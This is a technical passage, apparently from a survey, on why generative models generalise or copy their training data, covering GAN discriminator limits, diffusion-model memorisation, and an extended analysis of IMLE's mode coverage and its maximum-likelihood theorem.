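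A generator is optimal against this discriminator if it maps the n noise vectors onto the n training examples. With three examples and noise vectors −1, 0 and 1, a generator that returns the three training images at those inputs is optimal, even if it returns static for all other noise. Real GAN training draws fresh noise at every step, which prevents this but leads to p̂ instead of p when the discriminator is unlimited.

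Sinn and Rawat also tried adding noise to the discriminator's two input distributions. The best discriminator is then a ratio of smooth density estimates and no longer has to be flat, but a generator can still be optimal by just reproducing the training examples. They substituted this ratio for D in the GAN loss to get Kernel GAN, an objective with no discriminator to train. They proved that if the smoothing narrows at a suitable rate as n grows, this objective converges to a slightly biased version of the objective for the true distributions.

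### Limited discriminators generalise but miss detail

Arora and colleagues turned the problem into a definition. A distance d generalises if, with a number of samples polynomial in the dimension, the distance between the two samples is close to the distance between the two distributions:

|d(p, q) − d(p̂, q̂)| ≤ ε with high probability,

where q̂ is the empirical distribution of the generated samples.

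Jensen-Shannon divergence fails, by the argument above. So does Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If p and q are both N(0, I/d), their Wasserstein distance is zero, but two polynomial-sized samples from them are at least 1.1 apart in high dimensions. A generator that copies the training set is also at least 1.1 from the true distribution. A generator that always outputs the mean, 0, is only about 1 away, so total collapse scores better on Wasserstein distance than a perfect copy of the data.

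A discriminator with N weights does generalise. Arora and colleagues defined the neural net distance, which in its simplest form is the largest difference in average output that any such discriminator can achieve between two distributions. With φ as the function that the game applies to the discriminator's output, they proved that the sample distance is within ε of the true one when each sample has at least

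m = cNΔ² log(L L_φ N/ε)/ε²

points. Here c is a constant, Δ bounds the size of φ, L_φ is the steepness of φ, and L measures how quickly the discriminator's output changes with its weights. The proof has three steps:

1. Cover the space of weights with a finite grid, fine enough that every discriminator behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to N.
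2. For a single discriminator, the chance that its average over m points is off by more than about ε falls exponentially in mε².
3. Add up these chances over the grid. With m as above, the total is tiny, so all discriminators have accurate averages at once.

The bound also holds at every step of a training run of reasonable length. It requires a bounded φ, so it covers the original loss only after a small change that keeps the logarithm from going to minus infinity.

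By the same theorem, a generator that produces only m random samples of p is within ε of the optimum, because no discriminator of this size can tell those samples from p. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's number of weights. The m images needn't come from the training set, so the generator can have very low diversity without copying any training images.

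For example, suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the discriminator has one parameter, a threshold t, and outputs 1 if x exceeds t and 0 otherwise. If a generator produces only the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, equally often, the discriminator's average output on the generator's samples differs from its average on the data by at most 0.05 for any t. With a thousand evenly spaced values, the difference is at most 0.0005. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the generator and the data is still log 2 in both cases.

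The corollary shows that the objective permits such a generator, but gives no reason to expect training to find one. Its numbers are also loose. For a million weights and ε = 0.1, N/ε² is 100 million before including the constant and the logarithm. That many distinct images would look diverse to any user. It is also 500 times the size of CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, so unless the constant is very small, the generalisation bound wouldn't cover training on CelebA either.

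Later work looked for discriminators that avoid both problems. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) designs discriminators for a given class of generators, so that if they barely distinguish two distributions the generators can produce, the Wasserstein distance between those distributions is also small. In the example above, thresholds would be enough if the generator could produce only uniform distributions on an interval, because two intervals with different endpoints always differ at some threshold. The guarantee then needs only polynomially many samples, but it depends on knowing which distributions the generator can't produce. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) found that estimating the neural net distance between two distributions by computing it directly from their samples already achieves the best possible dependence on sample size.

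### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether GANs of the time had such low diversity. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Likewise, if a generator produces K images equally often, a sample of about 1.2√K images probably contains a repeat. They generated samples of s images, had a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and looked through those pairs for near-duplicates. If at least half of the samples contained one, they estimated that the generator could produce at most about s² distinct images.

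On CelebA, samples of only about 400 faces from a standard convolutional GAN were enough to make duplicates likely, which suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less than the size of the training set. A mixture of three such GANs, which Arora and colleagues had proposed to stabilise training, did no better. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to latent codes, needed samples of about 1,000, for an estimate of one million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a stronger GAN one class at a time. Samples of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed 500. For cars, this gives an estimate of 2,500 distinct images, less than half of the 6,000 in the dataset.

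The duplicates didn't look like their nearest training images, so the GANs weren't simply memorising. In a cruder experiment, Arora and Zhang widened only the discriminator, and the estimated number of distinct faces rose almost in proportion to its size before levelling off. This fits the theory, but a larger discriminator may also improve training in other ways.

The estimates assume that all images are about equally likely. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats itself otherwise, a sample of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time, however many images it can make. The fault would then be that it produces one image too often, not that it can make too few. People also have to judge what counts as a duplicate, and the test didn't work on the blurry faces produced by variational autoencoders. The results are for GANs from 2017, long before R3GAN.

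### An unlimited generator copies

Better discriminators can't solve the whole problem, because a divergence from the empirical distribution p̂ is zero only when the model distribution q equals p̂. A generator that can represent any distribution therefore minimises the divergence by reproducing the training set. Maximum likelihood also leads such a generator to reproduce the training set, by concentrating density in ever narrower spikes on the examples.

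In their IMLE paper, Li and Malik say that this argument also applies to IMLE. The IMLE loss, the squared distance from each training example to the nearest of m samples, is zero whenever all the examples are among the samples. If a generator outputs only the n training examples, each with equal probability, the probability that a given example is missing from the samples is (1 − 1/n)^m. For large n, this is about 37% when m = n and 0.005% when m = 10n.

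Copying is therefore optimal only in the limit of many samples. Suppose there are two training examples, 0 and 1, and the generator outputs a or 1 − a with equal probability. If all m samples land on the same side, one example has to be matched to the far value, so the expected loss is lowest when the two outputs are moved towards each other. The minimum is at a = 2^(−m), which is 0.25 for two samples and about 0.001 for ten. This gives some protection against exact copies, but only by averaging examples, which is not a useful kind of novelty.

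Li and Malik answered that real models have finite capacity, so their optimum need not be a copy of the training set. Limited capacity is one of three things that can prevent copying. The others are a loss that responds weakly to chance features of the sample and training that stops before the optimum.

### Stopping before the copy

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analysed the last two together. They removed the generator altogether and let the model be any density, so that its capacity couldn't explain anything. The discriminator was a simple kernel function with a penalty on its size, which turns the GAN loss into a squared MMD, a distance between average kernel features. Run for long enough on n examples, this model converges to p̂. But its distance from the true distribution at training time t is at most of the order of

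1/√t + t/√n,

for a fixed dimension and a target that is smooth enough relative to the starting density. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the influence of the particular sample. They balance at t = n^(1/3), where the error is of order n^(−1/6).

Halving that error takes 64 times as much data. Halving the distance from p̂ itself to the true distribution takes roughly 2^d times as much, so before the model converges to p̂, it comes much closer than p̂ to the true distribution. Yang and E concluded that the weakness Arora and colleagues had found in discriminators is an advantage, because a discriminator that is insensitive to fine detail is slow to detect which examples are in the training set. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) adds that a smooth generator further dampens the sampling error. Early stopping doesn't help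 with every loss, however. Yang and E suggest that training directly on Wasserstein distance moves the model straight towards p̂, without first bringing it close to the true distribution.

The most detailed recent work concerns diffusion models, whose training loss has the same flaw. The exact minimiser of that loss turns a noisy image into an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy one, and generation then ends on a training image. The same holds for flow models. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that Bertrand and colleagues concluded that flow models generalise precisely when the network fails to fit the optimum.

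Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long diffusion models train before they start copying their training images. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces, and counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. Good samples appeared after about 100,000 steps whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. This delay still grew with the number of images when every step used the whole training set, so repetition of the images wasn't the cause. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the network, the model can't represent the copying solution and never memorises.

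Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think this delay essentially answers the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise. They found that larger networks began to memorise CIFAR-10 sooner but reached better quality before they did, so using a smaller network to prevent copying sacrifices quality. They see what the network learns before it starts copying as the open question. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that a model can also overfit its training loss while its samples are still new, and Bonnaire and colleagues saw a consistent lag between overfitting and copying.

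FID doesn't detect the change from generating new images to copying training images. Marion and Wu computed it against both training and test images, and the two values stayed almost equal throughout. The training and test sets have nearly the same distribution, so samples close to one are close to the other. Measuring copying requires comparing samples with individual training images. The steps-per-image figure also comes from diffusion networks, and although one-pass generators have the same optimum, which is to copy the training data, they may not start copying after the same number of steps.

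Another test is to train two models on separate halves of a dataset and compare their outputs for the same noise. If the outputs agree, neither model can be copying its own half. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw such agreement in diffusion models trained on enough faces. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, worked out what such agreement implies for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. Two fitted Gaussian models agree once n is a moderate multiple of the dimension d, but they recover the special direction only when n exceeds d/β². For β = 0.5 this threshold is 4d, and the models' outputs are already more than 90% aligned by then. Maillard and Goldt also point out that two models can agree closely because both have dropped the same modes.

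## Matching every data point to its nearest sample: IMLE

IMLE trains a generator by pulling the nearest of m generated samples towards each training example. Maximum likelihood favours models that give the training examples high density, and Li and Malik observe that such models tend to produce samples close to those examples. In one dimension, if the model's density at an example is q, the nearest of m samples lies about 1/(2mq) away on average, so doubling the density halves the distance. IMLE minimises the distance, which requires only samples from the model, instead of maximising the density.

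Let x₁ to xₙ be the training examples and z₁ to z_m independent latent codes. The IMLE estimator is the choice of generator weights that minimises

E[ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖T(zⱼ) − xᵢ‖² ],

where i runs over the examples, j runs over the samples, and the average is over random draws of the codes. Li and Malik's definition requires m ≥ n. All the examples share the same m samples, and one sample can be the nearest to several of them. Some later methods draw a separate pool for each example, among them *WIMLE* (2026), which learns to predict the effects of actions in control tasks.

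### The algorithm

Training repeats the following round:

1. Draw m fresh latent codes and generate a sample from each.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples.
3. For each example in the batch, find the nearest sample and record its latent code.
4. Take L gradient steps. Each step picks a few examples from the batch, regenerates their samples from the recorded codes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distances.

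Step 4 is ordinary regression, in which the network learns to turn each code into the image paired with it. If the codes and images were paired at random, the network would learn to produce the average image for every code. Step 3 avoids this by pairing each image with a code that already produces a similar one.

As the weights change during step 4, a data point's nearest sample may change too, leaving the pairs out of date. For a fixed set of codes, the loss on the old pairs is never lower than the loss on updated pairs, so the inner steps reduce an upper bound on the loss for those codes. These steps may still increase the loss for the codes drawn in the next round.

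Implementations vary widely in how long they keep the pairs. In *Multimodal Image Synthesis with Conditional Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) used a version of IMLE to sharpen low-resolution photographs and took 200,000 gradient steps per matching. Each matching covered 640 images and each step used four, so the network trained on each image about 1,250 times with the same code. Vashist and Li match again after each pass through the data. In *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?*, Song and Lee (2026) apply IMLE to video prediction and match again for every batch.

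Each new matching can also pair a training image with a poor sample by chance. Vashist and Li show an image whose nearest sample looked right in one round and wrong in the next, because none of the latent codes drawn in that round fell in the right region. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so a few bad pairs can dominate an update.

### The cost of searching

Li and Malik used a fast nearest-neighbour algorithm they had developed earlier. Li, Peng and colleagues report that the search took less than 1% of their running time, but they searched only 100 candidates per image, once every 200,000 gradient steps. A full round on CIFAR-10 is much larger. Vashist and Li generate five samples for each of the 50,000 training images, or 250,000 samples in total. Comparing every sample with every image would mean 12.5 billion pairs. They use an exact search library that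 runs on graphics processors. The generator must also produce all 250,000 samples, although this requires no gradient computation.

More samples help, with diminishing returns. In a test on about 1,000 photographs of flowers, Vashist and Li's improved version of IMLE reached an FID of 23.6 with two samples per image, 14.9 with four and 13.4 with ten, after the same number of passes through the data.

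Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) did not train on ImageNet in *One Pass Is Not Enough* because the nearest-sample search would have exceeded their computing budget. Vashist and Li trained on ImageNet later that year, matching compressed representations from a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels.

### What counts as near

The original experiments compared images by the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, which can poorly reflect how similar the images look. For example, an image might consist of alternating black (0) and white (1) columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, so the mean squared difference is 1. A uniformly grey image with value 0.5 has a mean squared difference from the original of only 0.25. If both were samples, IMLE with pixel distance would match the original to the grey image, even though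 the shifted stripes look almost identical to the original.

Li and Malik note that IMLE also works with distances between a network's internal features, since these are Euclidean distances in another space. Li, Peng and colleagues combine pixel distance with the features of a pretrained image classifier, and Vashist and Li use a learned measure of perceptual similarity to match small images and faces to samples. How much it matters that every training image has a nearby sample therefore depends on how well the chosen distance measures similarity.

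### Why the direction of matching matters

Suppose the data are 0 and 10 and the generator produces 0.5, 1, 9 and 30. IMLE matches 0 to 0.5 and 10 to 9, for a loss of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Matching in the other direction, from each sample to its nearest data point, costs 0.25 + 1 + 1 + 400 = 402.25. Now suppose that all four samples sit at 0:

| Samples | Each data point to its nearest sample (IMLE) | Each sample to its nearest data point |
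|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 9, 30 | 1.25 | 402.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 0 |

The second set of samples misses half of the data. Matching each sample to its nearest data point still gives this set a perfect score, because every sample is realistic and the data point at 10 doesn't enter the sum. IMLE's sum has a term for each data point, so every point the generator misses adds to the loss.

IMLE can also escape the collapsed state. If the samples can move independently and the same sample at 0 is matched to both data points, gradient descent moves it to 5, halfway between them. At the next matching, the data point at 0 pairs with one of the samples still there, and the sample at 5 moves on to 10. The loss falls throughout. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that the classic GAN loss rises when one of two generated points leaves a real point that they share. However, an actual generator can't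 move its samples independently, because they all depend on the same weights.

Li, Peng and colleagues use the two directions of matching to explain how IMLE differs from GANs. Their diagram shows a GAN pushing each generated image towards the nearest real one. This is accurate for the nearest-neighbour discriminator they assume for simplicity, but it overstates the problem for an ordinary GAN. An ordinary discriminator is also trained on the real images the generator has missed, and the classic GAN loss is higher for a collapsed generator than for one that covers the data.

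### Samples that cost nothing

IMLE's loss of 1.25 does not depend on the sample at 30, so no gradient pulls that sample back towards the data. The loss would be the same if the sample were at 3,000. A small IMLE loss means that every training example has a sample nearby, but many samples may still be implausible.

The IMLE loss penalizes bad samples only weakly when the data fill a high-dimensional region. Suppose half of a generator's output is static and the other half is good. Only about m/2 of the m samples are then useful, so the loss is about the same as with m/2 good samples alone. If the region has k dimensions and m is large, the squared distance to the nearest sample shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/k), so halving m multiplies the loss by 2^(2/k). This factor is 4 on a line but only 1.07 in 20 dimensions.

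When the modes are separate, the penalty for producing bad images can almost disappear. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, a squared distance of 1 apart, with no variation within either kind. If a generator produces both equally often, the probability that none of its m samples matches a given data point is 2^(−m). If half of its output is static and the rest is split evenly between cats and dogs, that probability is (3/4)^m, which is 0.003 for m = 20 and less than one in a million for m = 50. A larger m therefore improves coverage but weakens the penalty for bad images.

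Li, Peng and colleagues considered this objection and replied that training adjusts the weights, not the individual samples, and that the model's total probability is always 1, so raising the density near real images must lower it elsewhere. They are right that removing the static would help, because more samples would then be available to match the data. But the gain is only what the generator would get from doubling m, which is very little in the examples above.

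Plain IMLE produces many poor images in practice. On the flower photographs, Vashist and Li measured a precision of only 0.45, and recall was only 0.46 even though the objective emphasizes coverage. FID was still falling when training stopped, so slow learning was probably part of the problem. Changes to the loss raised both precision and recall above 0.7 with essentially the same network and the same number of steps, which suggests that network capacity was not the main limit.

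### How much probability each mode gets

A generator can also cover every mode, produce only plausible samples, and still get the proportions wrong. Suppose there are two modes with no internal variation, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in the data and q₁ and q₂ in the model. A data point from the first mode has no sample at its own position with probability (1 − q₁)^m, so the expected loss is proportional to

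p₁(1 − q₁)^m + p₂(1 − q₂)^m.

At the minimum, when both modes are covered, p₁(1 − q₁)^(m−1) = p₂(1 − q₂)^(m−1). Song and Lee credit the general form of this condition to Bennett. If the common mode makes up 80% of the data, the best share for it in the model depends on m:

| m | Best share for the common mode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 16 | 52% |

As m grows, the optimum approaches equal shares whatever the true proportions are, because a few samples are enough to cover a mode with no variation and any more would be wasted. With 10,000 samples, even a mode that makes up 99% of the data would get only 50.01% of the output.

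Song and Lee tested this with a simulated ball that bounced off a wall in one of two directions, the more common one about 79% of the time. Models trained with m = 2, 4 and 16 produced the common direction in 82%, 65% and 57% of their samples. These shares are about four percentage points above the theoretical ones. A flow model that should have matched the data was also about four points too high, so the excess probably comes from how Song and Lee read the direction off the model's output.

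Real modes have internal variation, which changes the result. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) studied a version of this loss that researchers use to predict the paths of cars and pedestrians, with ordinary instead of squared distance. It concluded that for large m, the best model density is roughly proportional to the square root of the true density, so a place four times as likely as another in the data is only about twice as likely in the model. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian with 256 samples, the paper compared models proportional to different powers of the true density, and a power of 0.5 gave the lowest loss.

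Their theorem places no limit on the number of dimensions, but the scaling of nearest-neighbour distances suggests that the square root is right only in one dimension. In k dimensions the expected distance is proportional to q^(−1/k), so the best density is proportional to p^(k/(k+1)). For IMLE's squared distance the power is k/(k+2), which is 1/3 in one dimension and 0.91 in 20. The distortion is therefore small for smooth data with many dimensions, if m is large enough for every data point to have a sample very close to it.

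### Is collapse impossible?

Claims about IMLE's coverage have become stronger over time. Li and Malik's paper says that each data example has a nearby sample "at optimality", while their project page says without qualification that the method does not suffer from mode collapse. *WIMLE* says that the objective ensures mode coverage. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues make the strongest claim, arguing that giving every training image its own latent code makes mode collapse "impossible by construction".

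Several images may share the same nearest sample, so the construction doesn't give every image its own code. The objective can also favour collapse over coverage. If the data are again 0 and 10 and m = 1, a generator that always outputs 5 has a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. One that outputs 0 or 10 with equal probability misses each data point half the time, adding 100 to the loss each time, so its expected loss is 100. The collapsed generator therefore has the lower loss. With m = 10, its loss is still 50, but the other generator's expected loss falls to about 0.2.

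Ten samples are enough for two points but not for data that vary in many directions. Song and Lee analyzed the case where the data and model are both Gaussian in d dimensions, with the same mean and each with equal variance in every direction. For large d, the model with the lowest loss has a standard deviation of only e_m/√d times the true one, where e_m is the expected largest of m standard normal numbers. For d = 100, this is 18% of the true spread with 16 samples and 23% with 64. When every sample is likely to be far from a given data point, keeping the samples near the mean gives a lower loss. Their models' predictions also varied too little on real video of a robot arm, where the spread of the predictions was 0.45 times their error with 16 samples and 0.54 times with 64.

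Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues support their claim with a coverage lemma. Their generator has two parts: a mapper turns the latent code into a style code, and a decoder turns the style code into an image. For a training image x and a tolerance ε, the lemma assumes that:

- some style code w* gives an image within ε/2 of x
- small changes to w* change the image only slightly
- the mapper is continuous and sends some possible latent code close to w*.

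The probability that none of m random codes produces an image within ε of x then goes to zero as m grows. This is because, by continuity, a neighbourhood of latent codes gives images within ε of x. If a random code lands in that neighbourhood with probability a, the probability that none of the m codes gives such an image is at most (1 − a)^m.

The lemma is correct but assumes most of what needs proving. Its first and third assumptions mean that the generator can already produce an image close to x. The proof doesn't use the training loss, so the lemma applies equally to a GAN generator that meets the assumptions. The lemma also puts no lower limit on a. If a is one in a million, 100,000 samples will all miss the neighbourhood about 90% of the time, so in practice the generator has dropped the image.

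Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues use the lemma for a more modest claim, that their new mapper preserves coverage, and the argument works for plain IMLE. But they train with a variant that rejects candidates too close to any training image, and they say the lemma still holds because rejection leaves every code with positive density. However, rejection removes exactly the codes whose images are nearly identical to a training image x, so the lemma fails among the remaining candidates for any tolerance below the rejection threshold.

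A small final loss is better evidence of coverage. If the expected squared distance from a training image to its nearest sample is ℓ, then by Markov's inequality the distance exceeds r with probability at most ℓ/r². This bound applies only to the training examples, which may not include every mode. In another of Song and Lee's simulations, the ball could leave the wall in four directions, but each training scene had one recorded outcome. A model trained with m = 4 learned the recorded outcomes, and its coverage of the possible directions in new scenes fell from 77% to 46% during training. With m = 16, coverage reached 93%.

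### The 2018 experiments

Li and Malik tested IMLE on MNIST handwritten digits, the Toronto Faces Dataset and CIFAR-10. They used small fully connected networks with 100-dimensional latent codes for the digits and faces, and 20 convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had more capacity than was typical for GANs, because a model that has to cover all of the data needs more. The samples were recognisable and did not closely resemble their nearest training images. Li and Malik thought the model was underfitting, if anything.

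They also reported estimated log-likelihoods on test images, where higher is better:

| Method | MNIST | Toronto Faces |
|---|---|---|
| IMLE | 257 ± 6 | 2,139 ± 27 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2,057 ± 26 |
| Generative moment matching network (trained with MMD) | 147 ± 2 | 2,085 ± 25 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2,110 ± 50 |

IMLE has the highest score on both datasets, although its lead over the autoencoder on faces is within the combined uncertainty. The scores are Parzen window estimates, not the models' own likelihoods. A Parzen window places a Gaussian of fixed width s on each generated sample and averages the Gaussians to get a density. Li and Malik acknowledged that such estimates have known problems in high dimensions and that a good score does not necessarily mean a good fit.

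The measure also favours IMLE. With a narrow window, almost all of the density at a test image comes from the nearest sample, so the log-density is roughly a constant minus d²/(2s²), where d is the distance to that sample. Apart from the constant and the scale, this is the IMLE loss with test images in place of training images. Of the methods in the table, only IMLE trains directly on this squared distance.

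The Parzen score barely penalizes implausible samples either. If half of a generator's samples were replaced with noise, the estimated density at each test image would roughly halve. With enough samples, the score would then fall by only about log 2, or 0.69, compared with IMLE's lead of 32 over the GAN on MNIST.

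## When IMLE agrees with maximum likelihood

Li and Malik named IMLE after a theorem stating that, under certain conditions, the model that minimises the IMLE loss also maximises the likelihood of the data. If this held for neural generators, IMLE would share forward KL's heavy penalty for leaving out part of the data. However, the last step of the proof has a gap, and even Gaussians with free mean and variance fail the conditions. When the number of samples, m, is very large, IMLE does agree with maximum likelihood, but only if a correction missing from IMLE is added.

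### The theorem

Let θ be the model's parameters (for a generator, its network weights) and q_θ its density. Let Rᵢ(θ) be the expected squared distance from the data point xᵢ to the nearest of m samples from q_θ, so plain IMLE minimises the sum of the Rᵢ. The theorem also uses a function Ψ(u), the smallest value that the expected squared distance from the origin to the nearest sample can take over all θ with q_θ(0) = u.

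The theorem assumes that a single θ* maximises the likelihood, and it has six further conditions:

1. The density is continuous in x and differentiable in θ.
2. The family is closed under shifts: moving any model in any direction gives another model in the family.
3. For any two models, some third model has at least as much probability as either within every distance of the origin, and its density at the origin equals the larger of their two densities there.
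4. Far enough from θ*, every data point has a lower density than it has under θ*.
5. Ψ is differentiable everywhere.
6. Away from θ*, a certain reweighted version of the log-likelihood's gradient is never zero.

The conclusion is that θ* minimises

Σ cᵢ Rᵢ(θ), with cᵢ = −1/(Ψ′(uᵢ) uᵢ) and uᵢ = q_θ*(xᵢ).

(The printed theorem lacks the minus sign. Ψ is decreasing, so without it every coefficient would be negative and the best model would be as far from the data as possible.)

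Nobody can compute the coefficients cᵢ in advance, because they depend on the densities at θ*, the solution that training is supposed to find. In the special case where θ* gives every data point the same density, all the coefficients are equal, so θ* minimises the plain IMLE loss.

Li and Malik consider the conditions mild. They expect the sixth to hold for models with many parameters, because it fails only if two vectors are exactly orthogonal for every parameter at once. But it must hold at every θ other than θ*, which rules out all other local minima and saddle points of the reweighted loss. Neural networks also break the assumption of a unique θ*, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the output. The generators in the 2018 experiments also lacked ordinary densities, because each had a latent code with fewer dimensions than its data.

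### The proof

The proof connects density to distance in six steps:

1. Draw a ball around xᵢ that just reaches a random sample. The probability that its volume is below h, divided by h, tends to q_θ(xᵢ) as h shrinks. A high density at xᵢ therefore makes very small balls more likely.
2. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that one sample lies within squared distance t of xᵢ. All m samples lie further away with probability (1 − Fᵢ(t))^m, and Rᵢ(θ) is the area under this curve.
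3. Ψ is strictly decreasing. Take two densities u < u′ and the best model for each. Condition 3 supplies a model with density u′ whose curve F is at least as high as both. It cannot do better than the best model for u′, so the two curves must coincide. The best curve for u′ is therefore never below the best curve for u, and by step 1 it is strictly higher near zero. Its expected distance is smaller.
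4. By condition 2, any data point can play the part of the origin, so the same Ψ serves for all of them.
5. The sum of the terms −log q_θ(xᵢ) has zero gradient at θ*. Replacing each term by Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)) rescales its gradient, and the coefficient cᵢ undoes the rescaling at θ*, so the new sum also has zero gradient there. Condition 4 guarantees that a minimum exists, and condition 6 that there is no other candidate. Hence θ* minimises Σ cᵢ Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)).
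6. Replace Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)) by Rᵢ(θ).

The first five steps are sound if the conditions hold, but the sixth doesn't follow from them. Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)) is the smallest expected distance among all models with that density at xᵢ, while Rᵢ(θ) is the expected distance for one of those models. So Rᵢ(θ) ≥ Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)), but this inequality doesn't guarantee that the two functions have the same minimisers.

IMLE and maximum likelihood can disagree even on a single data point at 0. The model N(0, 1) has density 0.40 there, and the expected squared distance from the data point to one sample is 1. The model N(0.1, 0.0001) has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected squared distance is only about 0.01, but its density at 0 is about 10⁻²⁰ because 0 lies ten standard deviations from its mean. Maximum likelihood therefore strongly favors the first model, while IMLE with m = 1 strongly favors the second. With m =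 100, the expected squared distance to the nearest sample is about 0.0003 for the first model and 0.006 for the second, so IMLE also favors the first.

Li and Malik motivate the theorem by saying that a high density makes F grow quickly, and that a quickly growing F leaves a small area above it. But the density determines only how fast F starts to grow, while the expected distance depends on the whole curve.

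The sixth step is valid if Rᵢ(θ) depends on θ only through the density at xᵢ. Gaussians with a free mean θ and a fixed variance of 1 have this property, because Rᵢ(θ) and the density at xᵢ both depend only on how far xᵢ is from the mean. With m = 1, the IMLE loss for this family is Σ ((xᵢ − θ)² + 1). It is smallest when θ is the average of the data, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

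### Gaussians with a free variance

Li and Malik give Gaussians with free mean and variance as an example of a family that meets condition 3. They observe that the variance can be made arbitrarily small, and that shifting the mean then keeps the density at 0 equal to the required value. Shrinking the variance and shifting the mean in this way also makes Ψ useless.

To keep the density of N(μ, s²) at 0 equal to u, the mean must be

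μ = s √(2 log(1/(us√(2π)))).

As s goes to zero, so does μ, since the square root grows far more slowly than s shrinks. For u = 0.1 and one sample:

| Standard deviation s | Mean μ | Expected squared distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.0013 |

The distance can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the minimum in the definition of Ψ does not exist. Using the greatest lower bound instead gives Ψ(u) = 0 for every u. Ψ is then flat, so the third step of the proof fails and the coefficients require division by zero. This holds for any m.

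Condition 4 also fails, at least in the form the proof needs. As s shrinks, a Gaussian centred on one data point gives that point an arbitrarily high density, and no closed, bounded region of valid parameters contains all of these Gaussians.

These failures change the answer. Take the data −2 and 2, for which the maximum-likelihood Gaussian is N(0, 4). It gives both points the same density, so this would be the special case in which plain IMLE is exact. With m = 1, though, the loss is

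(2 − μ)² + (2 + μ)² + 2s²,

and the minimum is at μ = 0 and s = 0. The best Gaussian has no variance at all. For m = 2, with the mean at 0, the loss per data point is 4 + s² − (s/√π) E|Y|, where Y follows N(4, 2s²). Minimising this, and integrating numerically for m = 10, gives the following variances:

| m | Best variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| Limit of large m | 4 |

The theorem covers every m ≥ 1, although the definition of IMLE requires at least as many samples as data points. Here m = 2 satisfies this, but the variance is still only a third of the maximum-likelihood value.

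### Many samples

Why does a large m help? When m is large, the nearest sample is so close that the density hardly changes between it and the data point. Let κ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A ball of radius r around x then contains a given sample with probability of about κ r^d q(x), and all m samples miss it with probability of about exp(−m κ r^d q(x)). Averaging r² over this distribution gives

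R ≈ Γ(1 + 2/d) (κ m q(x))^(−2/d),

where Γ is the gamma function. In one dimension this is 1/(2m²q(x)²). The expected distance now depends on the model only through its density at x, which is what the sixth step of the proof requires.

Plain IMLE then minimises Σ q_θ(xᵢ)^(−2/d), while maximum likelihood minimises Σ −log q_θ(xᵢ). Both reward high density at the data points, but the first sum gives more influence to points where the density is low. For −2 and 2 the difference disappears by symmetry. For −2, 0 and 2, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v has an IMLE loss proportional to

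v (1 + 2e^(4/v)),

which is lowest at v = 3.46. The maximum-likelihood variance is 8/3, or 2.67. Adding more samples doesn't reduce this discrepancy.

The theorem's coefficients do remove it. In the large-m limit they are proportional to q_θ*(xᵢ)^(2/d), which in this example gives a weight of 1 to the middle point and 0.22 to each outer point. The weighted loss is then proportional to v (1 + 0.446e^(4/v)), which is minimized at v = 2.67. So the theorem's form is correct in this limit, even though this family doesn't meet its conditions.

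The coefficients matter even when the variance is fixed. For the data 0, 0 and 3, and Gaussians with variance 1, for which the sixth step is sound, the maximum-likelihood mean is 1. As m grows, the plain IMLE estimate approaches 1.41, the value of θ that minimizes 2e^(θ²) + e^((3 − θ)²), because IMLE gives the isolated point at 3 more weight than maximum likelihood does.

Li and Malik acknowledge that dropping the coefficients changes the objective. They describe the plain loss as an upper bound on the weighted one and argue that the bound is usually fairly tight. They say a model with reasonable capacity would not give some data points a much higher density than others, because that would lower the product of the densities.

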